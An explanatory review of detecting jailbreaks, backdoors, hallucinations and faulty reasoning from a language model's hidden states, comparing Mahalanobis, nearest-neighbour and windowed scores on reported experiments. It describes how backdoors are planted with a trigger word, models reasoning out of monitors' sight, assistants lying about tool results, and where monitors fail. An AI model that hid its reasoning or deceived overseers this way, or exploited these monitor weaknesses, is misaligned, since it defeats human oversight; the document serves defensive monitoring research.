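# Detecting anomalies in how a language model's hidden states change from token to token

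## Hidden states as a sequence, and the anomalies sought in them

A large language model produces text one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and for each token it computes a series of internal vectors called hidden states. Hidden-state anomaly detection means reading these vectors, often while the model is still answering, and flagging those that differ from the ones seen in normal answers. Researchers have used it to look for answers that a safety-trained model should have refused, secretly planted behaviour, invented facts and faulty reasoning. Some detectors score how the hidden states change from one token to the next, on the theory that these changes carry information that single states and averages of states lack. That theory needs testing, because a simpler score that ignores the order of the states might work just as well.

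Hidden states are worth examining because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow monitoring are weakening. In its tests, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

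### From text to a grid of vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises that vector repeatedly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, write the work of one layer as two steps. Attention mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to what was already there and rescales the sum:

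a(l,t) = Norm( h(l−1,t) + Attention( h(l−1,1), …, h(l−1,t) ) )

h(l,t) = Norm( a(l,t) + MLP( a(l,t) ) )

The vector h(l,t) is the hidden state at layer l for token position t. Layer 0 is the embedding and layer L is the last. Attention at position t uses only position t and earlier ones. Many of the experiments use Llama models, which rescale before each step instead of after it, but this makes no difference here.

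After the last layer, the model converts h(L,t) into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs it through the same layers to get the next set of probabilities. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns against treating generated states as a simple continuation of prompt states, because the model itself increasingly produces the context behind a generated state, whereas the user fixes the context behind a prompt state. The two kinds of state also behaved differently when the researchers averaged them.

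*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares two Llama models. The one with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and the one with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each. Even the smaller model produces about 131,000 numbers per token, not counting the embedding.

It helps to lay the states out as a grid. Here is a corner of one, for four tokens and the first three layers:

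| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 3 | h(3,1) | h(3,2) | h(3,3) | h(3,4) |
| layer 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) | h(2,4) |
| layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) |
| layer 0 (embedding) | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) | h(0,4) |

A token trajectory follows one layer across successive tokens, and a layer trajectory follows one token through successive layers. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure change along both. Where h(l,t) is the hidden state at layer l and token t, they take the length of h(l,t) − h(l,t−1) for the token trajectory and of h(l,t) − h(l−1,t) for the layer trajectory. They exclude layer 0 from the first measure because change there reflects only which token followed which.

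Papers use "trajectory" for a sequence of hidden states across either tokens or layers, and a reader who misses the difference will compare largely unrelated results. Anderson's trajectories run across tokens at the final layer, whereas those in Saghir (2026), *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, run across layers. "Velocity" also has two meanings. Anderson uses it for the step from one token's state to the next, but *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the step from one layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. A detector based on this layer-to-layer velocity doesn't measure how hidden states change from token to token, because it reads them at only one token position.

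### Capturing the states

Both ways of obtaining the grid require access to the model's internals. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model have this access, but ordinary customers of a chat service do not.

One method copies the chosen states as the model generates each token. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this at eight layers so that it can interrupt a harmful answer partway through. The other method, which Anderson uses, waits until the answer is complete and then runs the prompt and answer through the model together in a single pass. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot alter earlier states, and the second pass recovers the same states as the first, apart from rounding, if it uses exactly the same tokens. Rerunning is convenient for experiments, but a detector that depends on it can only judge an answer once it is complete.

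Anderson numbers the states so that state 0 belongs to the last token of the prompt and state t to the t-th generated token. At one layer, a response of T tokens therefore gives a matrix of T+1 rows, one per hidden state. State 0 precedes the answer and supplies the probabilities for its first token. Furuya and Tanimura leave it out and start from state 1. At Anderson's limit of 512 generated tokens, with two bytes per number, the matrix for one layer of the smaller model takes about 4 megabytes, and all 32 layers would take over 130 megabytes. This is one practical reason to keep only one or a few layers.

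### What the detectors look for

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training should have blocked. Zhou and colleagues contrast the harmless request "Write a tutorial on how to make a website" with the same request about a bomb, followed by a string of characters an attacker optimised to keep the model from refusing.

A backdoor comes from tampering with the training data or the model file. Suppose someone adds training examples in which a rare code word always precedes malicious output. The trained model then behaves normally in every test that doesn't include the code word.

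A hallucination is false content in a fluent answer, as when a lawyer asks for precedents and gets the name and date of a case that no court ever heard. In failed reasoning, a model asked how many zeros 100! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100) ends with may write a page of plausible working and conclude 20, when the answer is 24.

The word "anomaly" fits some of these four better than others. Jailbreaks and backdoors involve an attacker and should be rare in ordinary traffic, but on a hard set of maths problems wrong answers can outnumber right ones, so a failed solution is not always statistically unusual. All four are things people want to separate from good behaviour using hidden states.

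There is decent evidence that hidden states differ between normal and anomalous cases, even when the order of the tokens is ignored. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation-based distance between representations of different queries in the last block of Llama-2-7b-chat. Normal queries were on average 0.167 from one another and 0.333 from jailbreak queries. A classifier they trained on activation features reached average accuracies of 97% for jailbreaks, 92% for backdoors and 83% for hallucinations, which suggests that hallucinations affect the activations less than attacks do.

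### Odd tokens, odd contexts and odd runs

Statisticians distinguish between a point anomaly, a contextual anomaly and a collective anomaly, and the distinction bears directly on whether order should help.

A point anomaly is a single token's hidden state that would be unusual anywhere in the sequence, so a detector can identify it from that state alone. For example, a fragment of an optimised attack string might produce a vector far from anything in the reference set, the collection of examples that the detector treats as normal.

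A contextual anomaly is a hidden state that would be normal elsewhere but is unusual in its context. For example, a line about heating a solvent fits in a chemistry lesson but is out of place in a bedtime story, and some role-playing jailbreaks read roughly like a story with such a line in it. The detector therefore has to take context into account. Attention has already mixed earlier tokens into each state, but researchers dispute how much of the past a single state contains.

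In a collective anomaly, each hidden state looks normal on its own, but the sequence is abnormal. Liu and colleagues describe jailbreaks this way, as sustained drift rather than isolated spikes. They found that the hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of benign prompts. As the model generated its answer, its hidden states moved away from the benign region and towards the harmful one.

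Other targets may appear elsewhere in the sequence. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models often state their answer in the first sentence, and it found that detection improved when the state was read at the end of that sentence instead of at the end of the response. *Before the Last Token* (2026) studies jailbreak prompts in which signs of unsafe content appear early and then collapse by the final prompt token. In both cases, a detector that reads only the last state reads the wrong position. But a detector can read more positions without using their order.

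Suppose a detector gives six successive tokens in one response the scores 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and those in another 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5. A static score either ignores the order of the states or uses only one of them. The mean (3), the maximum (5) and the last token's score (5) are all static, and they are the same for both responses. An order-aware score can tell the responses apart, for instance by looking for three high values in a row. This helps if the first pattern marks a jailbreak and the second is harmless noise. If jailbreaks simply contain more high values than normal answers do, pooling (combining the tokens' scores into one, here by taking the mean) detects them without using order. The kind of drift that Liu and colleagues observed is compatible with either possibility.

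### What a detector learns from

Some detectors learn from normal data alone. Saghir's distance score uses 200 to 250 normal inputs to establish a centre and a typical spread, and treats distance from that centre as a sign of trouble. Because the method needs no examples of attacks, it may also detect new ones. But it measures how unusual an input is rather than how harmful, so it may flag a harmless request in a rare dialect and miss a hateful message in everyday language.

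A second group of methods uses both benign and harmful reference data. Liu and colleagues define a benign region and a malicious region using the hidden states from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. Their basic score is a state's Mahalanobis distance from the benign region minus its Mahalanobis distance from the malicious one. This measure accounts for how much the reference states vary in each direction. An unusual but harmless input tends to produce a state far from both regions, so the two distances partly cancel. *Before the Last Token* applies the same idea to whole sequences of states. It fits one probability model to harmful prompts and another to benign prompts, then compares how likely a new sequence is under each.

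Liu and colleagues build both regions from the tokens of instructions but then score the tokens of replies. They use instructions partly because models refuse many malicious requests, which leaves no harmful reply to learn from. Because prompt states differ from generated states, some of the apparent drift could come from the switch from reading the prompt to writing the reply. They also track benign replies, which is the right check for this, and the jailbreak replies separate from those too.

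The third option is to learn from labelled outcomes. Researchers label examples as jailbroken or not, or correct or not, and train a classifier to tell them apart. A small classifier that does this from hidden states is called a probe. Detection is usually easiest with this option, because the labels identify which differences matter. However, the classifier can also learn accidental differences between the classes, such as length or topic.

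The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Before the Last Token* models its two classes separately but picks the alarm threshold that best separates labelled training prompts. Furuya and Tanimura's score is a fixed formula that needs no training, but they designed it after comparing correct and incorrect solutions, so they knew which direction to expect. Saghir strictly counts a method as semi-supervised if it uses labelled validation data to decide whether high or low scores are bad.

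### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting one half. For example, if two anomalous responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The anomalous response scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the lower-scoring anomalous response had scored 0.5 instead, that pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

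An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the score tends to rank normal examples as more anomalous than the actual anomalies. On one collection of hateful and ordinary messages, Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644, so the features did contain information that helps separate the two kinds of message.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a detector to raise alarms requires choosing one. The false-positive rate is the share of normal examples that a detector flags at a given threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.6 catches one anomaly and flags no normal response. Lowering it to 0.4 catches both anomalies at a false-positive rate of one in three. Liu and colleagues report a rate below 1.5% for their full system. If one conversation in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a rate of 1.5% would still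 produce about 150 false alarms for every jailbreak.

When a detector runs during generation, the timing of its alarm also matters. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of the anomaly and the alarm. It is hard to measure because someone has to decide at which token an answer turned harmful. The closest figure Liu and colleagues report is drift latency, the number of steps before a jailbroken response crosses their threshold. It was more than 37 for Llama-2-7B and almost none for Vicuna-7B. They count from the start of the response, so the figure includes any harmless opening and reflects the model's resistance as well as the detector's speed. Their "detection latency" of 5.2 milliseconds per token is the computing time that the monitoring adds.

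## Scores that ignore token order

The simplest static scores come from general statistics. Each one compares a vector with the vectors in the reference set, so the same formulas work for hidden states, factory sensor readings or photographs. A detector that follows hidden states over time has to outperform these scores to justify the extra work.

### Distance from the reference mean

The most basic score is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance from a hidden state h to the mean μ of the reference set. It treats a departure of a given size the same way in every direction, even though normal states vary far more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance, which *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes as a classical tool for finding outliers, allows for this. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of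 coordinates:

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Suppose hidden states had only two uncorrelated coordinates, with a reference mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (2, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 2, but it is only one standard deviation from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(2²/4) = 1. The point (0, 1) has a Euclidean distance of 1 and a Mahalanobis distance of √(1²/0.25) = 2. The first point is more anomalous by Euclidean distance, and the second by Mahalanobis distance.

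With no correlation, the formula reduces to dividing each coordinate's departure by its standard deviation:

D(h) = √( Σⱼ ((hⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)² )

(Here Σⱼ means a sum over coordinates.) Many detectors use this diagonal version even when the coordinates are correlated, because it needs only one variance per coordinate. But it misses unusual combinations of values. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the diagonal version gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same distance, 1.41. The full version gives 1.03 and 4.47, because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together, and in the second point they have opposite signs.

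Both versions magnify departures in directions where normal states hardly vary. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses the diagonal version because its clearest anomalies appeared in low-variance dimensions of the change from layer to layer. In other experiments, described below, the useful signal was in high-variance directions.

### Thousands of dimensions, hundreds of examples

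The covariance matrix for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred examples. Two hundred examples vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 3,897 is zero and the matrix has no inverse. A new state will nearly always differ from the mean in some of those zero-variance directions. A detector that ignores them may miss the anomaly, but if it assigns them a tiny arbitrary variance, they dominate the score and ordinary new inputs look extreme.

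If the detector ignores directions in which the reference examples don't vary, all 200 examples generally end up at the same Mahalanobis distance, about 14.1, regardless of their text. Their scores therefore can't be used to predict how new normal inputs will score, and anyone choosing an alarm threshold needs normal examples that weren't used in the fit. Having somewhat more examples than dimensions makes the covariance matrix invertible but doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest variances are still underestimated and the inverse gives them the most weight.

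Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It blends the estimated covariance S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ(λ) = (1 − λ) S + λ m I

Here m is the average variance in S, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least λm, so the inverse exists. At λ = 1 the ranking is the same as for Euclidean distance. In the two-coordinate example, m is 2.125. With λ = 0.1, the distances of (2, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.02 and 1.51, so (0, 1) is still more anomalous. With λ = 0.5, they are 1.14 and 0.92, so (2, 0) is more anomalous, as it is under Euclidean distance.

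The choice of λ therefore matters, and a standard formula by Ledoit and Wolf estimates it from the data. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) used shrinkage to spot user requests outside the categories a dialogue system handles. With five or ten examples per category, shrinkage beat the ordinary covariance estimate on various datasets. But a result labeled "Mahalanobis" can be close to a Euclidean one in practice. One test in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) used 150 rows of data and only six features. The formula gave λ = 0.79, and switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance changed the result from −0.149 to −0.147.

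A detector can also reduce the number of dimensions before computing the distance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference states vary most, and the detector uses only the top few. TrajGuard (Liu et al.) combines PCA with shrinkage.

Vector normalisation removes differences in length between hidden states. It divides each hidden state h by its length, h/‖h‖, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) and only direction counts. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, points out that hidden states grow longer with depth in the usual transformer design, and that length may reflect how strongly a concept is present more than which concept it is. Normalising also removes any anomaly that shows up only in the length. It removes just one dimension out of thousands, so the covariance problem remains.

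### Neighbours, residuals and random splits

Distance from a mean makes most sense when the normal states form a single cluster. If half the reference set is computer code centred on (−10, 0) and half is conversation centred on (10, 0), a state at (0, 0) is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero even though it resembles nothing in the reference set.

A nearest-neighbour detector stores all the reference states and scores a new state by its distance to the k-th closest one. It has to search the whole reference set for each new state, and any faults in the distance measure affect the score. *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, which looks for defects in photographs of industrial products, first rescales the space so that the variance is equal in all directions. Straight-line distances between neighbours then take the covariance into account.

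The local outlier factor also allows for some regions of the reference set being denser than others. Let r(b) be the distance from a reference state b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The detector then takes three steps:

1. For each of the k nearest neighbours b of the new state a, it computes reach(a, b), the larger of r(b) and the distance from a to b.
2. It takes the density at a to be 1 divided by the mean of these reach values, and does the same at each neighbour.
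3. It divides the neighbours' average density by the density at a.

A score near 1 is normal. A state about 2 units from its neighbours scores about 4 if the neighbours are 0.5 units apart, but about 1 if they are themselves 2 units apart.

The PCA residual measures what the main directions of variation leave out. If the columns of V are the top principal components, the score is

r(h) = ‖ (h − μ) − V Vᵀ (h − μ) ‖

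In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, keeping one component means keeping the first coordinate. The residual is then 0 for (2, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Mahalanobis distance within that component is 1 for (2, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), so the two scores can rank the same points in opposite order.

An isolation forest scores states without computing distances. It builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the reference states at a random cut-off on a random coordinate until every state is alone. Unusual states tend to separate after few splits. The score for a state h is 2^(−E[p(h)]/c(n)), where E[p(h)] is the average number of splits needed to isolate h across the trees and c(n) is the average expected for n ordinary points. Scores close to 1 indicate anomalies. With thousands of coordinates, most random cuts fall on irrelevant ones, which is a reason to expect modest results on hidden states.

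### From many tokens to one score

A response of 300 tokens has 300 hidden states at each layer, and a static detector must turn them into one score. It can pool the vectors into a single vector and score that. Last-token pooling keeps only h(l,T), the state of the final token. Mean pooling takes (1/T) Σₜ h(l,t), and maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. The detector can instead score each token separately and take the mean or maximum of the scores.

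The order of these operations makes a difference. Using the same reference as before, suppose a response has two hidden states, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their mean is (0, 0), which has a Mahalanobis distance of 0. But each state has a distance of 1, so the mean token score is 1. If all the distances use the same μ and Σ, an exact relation holds between their squares, with h̄ for the mean state:

mean of D²(hₜ) = D²(h̄) + mean of (hₜ − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hₜ − h̄)

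The last term is the spread of the response's states around their own average. Mean token scores include it, but the score of the mean vector does not. Shuffling the states changes neither score. Spread matters for trajectory methods because states that change a lot from token to token also tend to be spread out, so a detector that appears to measure movement could instead be measuring spread, which doesn't depend on token order.

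*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches as ways to reject a model's worst answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. A score of 0 means a method did no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it ranked them perfectly. Mahalanobis distances of averaged vectors scored close to or below 0 in most cases. Averages of squared token-level distances scored higher on every dataset except one of dialogue summaries, where the methods were about equal.

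Some of that gain comes from the choice of reference set. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the token-level mean and covariance only to tokens from answers judged correct enough, and this selection alone added 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. Using tokens also gives many more vectors for estimating the covariance, though tokens from the same answer are not independent.

They then trained a regression on the token-level scores from all layers, plus the probability the model gave its own answer. The regression did well on familiar tasks but poorly on some new ones. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its result fell from 0.353 to 0.122 when the training data came only from other datasets.

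Averaging scores over a long response can hide a few odd tokens. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Average perplexity worked well for detecting flattery, which affects many tokens, but poorly when an assistant lied about the result of a software call, which affects few. Taking the maximum score keeps the signal from a rare odd token but is prone to false alarms. If each normal token independently had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a normal response of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of raising an alarm.

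There is good evidence that several generated states together carry more information than any one of them. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 picture captions and recorded the final-layer states of 128 generated tokens. They then measured how well the similarities between these states matched the similarities an image model found between the pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mean pooling scored 0.411, maximum pooling 0.351 and the best single token position 0.291. Averaging the prompt's states instead scored 0.184, about the same as the best single positions near the end of the prompt.

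The researchers also shuffled the generated tokens and ran the scrambled text through the model again. Agreement with the pictures fell but stayed above chance. So a mean of hidden states ignores the order of the states but still depends on word order, because attention uses word order in computing each state. These results don't concern anomaly detection, and a vector that represents a scene well need not reveal a jailbreak. But they do mean that a trajectory method that beats the last token may be benefiting from more tokens and not from their order, so mean pooling is a fairer baseline.

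### The quirky models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) broadly compares static detectors. EleutherAI, the research organisation behind the project, had already published two updates on the work. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, aims to detect when a model produces its answer through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks fine.

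The team fine-tuned models on simple questions, such as whether a certain character thinks a city's population exceeds some number. The training data gave the right answer if the character was Alice and the answer from a consistent but unreliable rule if it was Bob. The team trained the detectors only on Alice's easiest questions and tested whether they could tell Alice from Bob on the hardest ones.

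The first results, from 2023, had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned the quirk well. However, a detector could have scored perfectly just by checking whether the name was Alice. The team therefore created 16 names for each type of character, used four of the Alice-like names in the reference set, and tested on the twelve others of each type, which made most of the tasks harder.

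EleutherAI's first update reported that Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, averaged an AUROC of 0.871 on these harder tasks. The local outlier factor averaged 0.846. Mahalanobis distance within the top principal components averaged only 0.796, so the discarded directions seem to have held useful information. Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on every task except science questions, sentiment and logical inference. The science task was arguably unfair, since the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones.

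Mahalanobis distance did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.866) as on those where they would differ (0.856). So it largely detected the type of character in the prompt, or the mode of answering that goes with it, rather than false answers. This suits the purpose of the experiment.

One detector did considerably better, averaging 0.936, but it had the advantage of using the whole unlabelled batch of test questions to find directions in which the batch varied more than the reference set. A monitor can't use this method if it has to classify the first attack it encounters.

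Johnston and colleagues later reported these averages for detectors without access to the test batch:

| What the detector reads | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Normalising flow output | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow output | The flow's own density | – | 0.581 |
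| Sparse autoencoder features | Count of features new to the detector | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.729 |
| Attribution estimates | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution estimates | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

The Mistral figure for Mahalanobis distance on hidden states is lower than in the first update, and it is now below the figure for the local outlier factor. This ranking is only weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

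The results for Llama were more disappointing. Averaged over all detectors, scores on the arithmetic tasks were still between 0.89 and 0.97, but scores on the other tasks were between 0.42 and 0.53, which is roughly chance. On three of those other tasks, Llama had not really learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, where the average scores were 0.49 and 0.53. EleutherAI concluded in its second update that a model can develop odd behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect, and it gave the work lower priority.

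A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one, and it can in principle capture shapes that a mean and covariance cannot. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. It works on one state at a time, unlike the sequence autoencoders used in trajectory methods. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output gave nearly the same result on each task as it did on the raw states, and the sparse features did slightly worse. Using the flow's own density as the score worked much less well. The team trained both networks on the original Llama and not on the quirky versions, which may have hurt their results.

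These detectors also tended to do well and badly on the same tasks and layers. Across them, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. Its correlation was only 0.60 with that of a detector that used attribution, which estimates how much the yes-or-no answer would change if parts of the model's activity were replaced with their averages. What a detector measured mattered more than how it scored the measurements. If this holds more widely, another distance on the same hidden states is unlikely to help much, and a trajectory method has a better chance if token order adds new information.

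The separation between the Alice and Bob states explained most of the static detectors' successes and failures. The team measured it as the squared distance between the average Alice state and the average Bob state, divided by the total variance of the states. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The experiments can't show whether trajectories would have helped where static detection failed, because a yes-or-no answer leaves almost no generated text to follow.

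### Angles and sparse features

Two papers from 2026 report better results with static scores. Llorente-Saguer's detector, LatentBiopsy, reads only the last token of the prompt. It takes 200 safe prompts, finds the first principal component c of their hidden states, and computes the angle between each state and c:

θ = arccos( h·c / ‖h‖ )

It then fits a normal distribution to the 200 angles. A new prompt's score is the negative log of its probability density under that distribution, so both unusually large and unusually small angles count as anomalous. Across six versions of two small Qwen models, the AUROC for separating plainly harmful requests from ordinary instructions was between 0.937 and 0.964. It was 1.000 for separating them from harmless prompts that sound aggressive. The method worked about as well on versions whose ability to refuse had been removed. A two-component version of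 the method worked best when it kept only the ten directions of greatest variance, contrary to the findings about low-variance directions.

These figures probably overstate the detector's performance. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the evaluation prompts, although the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. A greater concern is that the harmful prompts had almost identical angles. In one model family, their standard deviation was about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggests that the harmful prompts may share a narrow sentence template. If so, the detector could be recognising the template, and it might do worse on varied jailbreaks.

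The paper also reports that harmful prompts lie further from c than safe ones in one model family (1.80 against 1.17 radians) and closer to it in the other (1.34 against 1.82). But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing c turns θ into π − θ. This would change the second pair to 1.80 and 1.32, close to the first, so the difference between the families may come only from the choice of sign. The detection results don't depend on the sign, because the score treats both directions alike.

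Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used much more data, with about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models, and read the last token of the response. Their starting point is that similar safe inputs activate largely the same few sparse autoencoder features. In Llama 3 8B, 22 principal components were enough to explain 90% of the variance within a typical cluster of safe inputs, out of 16,384 features. The simpler of their two detectors works like this:

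1. Convert the hidden states of the safe examples to sparse features and group them into clusters.
2. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe examples, typically a few hundred at most.
3. Find the cluster centre nearest to the new input, and add up the absolute differences from it over the features kept.

Over the five larger models and three kinds of unsafe content, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.904. Chen and colleagues' second detector, which learns a separate set of features and a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster, reached 0.909. Both are only small improvements on plain Mahalanobis distance (0.893) and a mixture of several normal distributions (0.903). When they picked the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which sounds more local, the average dropped to 0.790, an awkward result for the theory. Limiting the number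 of features clearly helped on the two largest models but made almost no difference on the three mid-sized ones.

These AUROCs also make the detectors look better than they would be in use. At a 5% false-positive rate, Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe examples on the five larger models, while a linear probe trained with labels caught 91% to 96%. Much of the information was therefore available in a single hidden state, but the anomaly detectors couldn't use it because they had no labels. A trajectory method that learns from labels should be compared with a labelled static probe as well as an unlabelled distance.

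### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

All these scores measure unfamiliarity, so they can flag harmless traffic when it changes. Feng and colleagues tested this on eight sets of conversations that were not in a safety classifier's training data. Seven of the sets were of kinds the classifier had not been trained on. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone caught an average of 38.8% of the bad behaviour across the eight sets. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, with most of the gain on jailbreaks and scheming. Both versions flagged fewer than one in ten of the deceptive software calls.

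They then translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, and the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. To apply this fix, someone has to notice the problem first and check that the new inputs are harmless.

Chen and colleagues had the same trouble when they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test. The AUROC of their simpler detector fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model, and on three of the six models it did worse than chance. They found that the new harmless examples and the unsafe ones mostly fell into different clusters, so they rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of each group. This raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the detector still used only one hidden state per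 response.

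## Sliding windows and running averages

The simplest way to bring token order into a detector is to score a short run of consecutive hidden states instead of a single state or a whole response. A sliding window covers the last w tokens and moves forward by one each time the model generates a token. Most detectors that use a window average some per-token quantity over it, because averaging partly cancels random fluctuations but not a lasting drift. The benefit depends on how correlated the fluctuations of neighbouring tokens are, and averaging can make detection worse if the anomaly is much shorter than the window.

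### Three calculations under one name

"Sliding window" can refer to three different calculations. Let s be any static score, such as Mahalanobis distance, and let the sums run over the last w tokens up to token t:

- Score averaging: A(t) = (1/w) Σᵢ s( h(l,i) )
- State averaging: B(t) = s( (1/w) Σᵢ h(l,i) )
- Concatenation: C(t) = s( [ h(l,t−w+1), …, h(l,t) ] )

Concatenation joins the states end to end into one long vector, and the detector learns what is normal from joined-up windows of normal text.

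A toy case shows how the three differ. Let each hidden state be a single number with a normal mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the correlation be 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, 0.8² between tokens two apart, 0.8³ between tokens three apart, and so on, which statisticians call a first-order autoregressive process. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, three windows of four tokens give these results:

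| States in the window | Score averaging | State averaging | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 5.29 |

Concatenation is the only method that distinguishes the last two windows, which contain the same values in different orders. It can do this because it accounts for correlations between positions. If the tokens were independent, the squared distance of the concatenated window would be the sum of the tokens' squared distances, and their order would not matter.

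Averaging the scores in a window gives the same result as scoring the average state whenever the score is linear, like the raw output of a linear probe. With squared Mahalanobis distance, the two results differ by the spread of the states within the window, just as pooled scores and pooled vectors differ over a whole response. State averaging also needs a reference set of averaged windows, because the mean of eight states usually varies less than a single state. A detector that compares this mean with single normal states will miss anomalies.

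Score averaging needs the least memory of the three, since the detector keeps only the last w scores. With w = 8 and 4,096 numbers per state, state averaging has to keep 32,768 numbers so it can remove the oldest state from the average when a new one arrives. Concatenation keeps the same 32,768 numbers but also needs a model of how they vary together. A full covariance matrix for them has about 537 million distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for a single state, so in practice the detector has to compress the states first.

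The calculations also differ in delay. If the hidden states shift and stay shifted, an eight-token average contains half of the shift after four tokens and all of it after eight. Concatenation can react sooner. If the toy process jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the distance of a concatenated eight-token window is 1.67 at the first changed token, peaks at 1.86, and settles at 1.33 once the jump has left the window, which is when the average responds most strongly.

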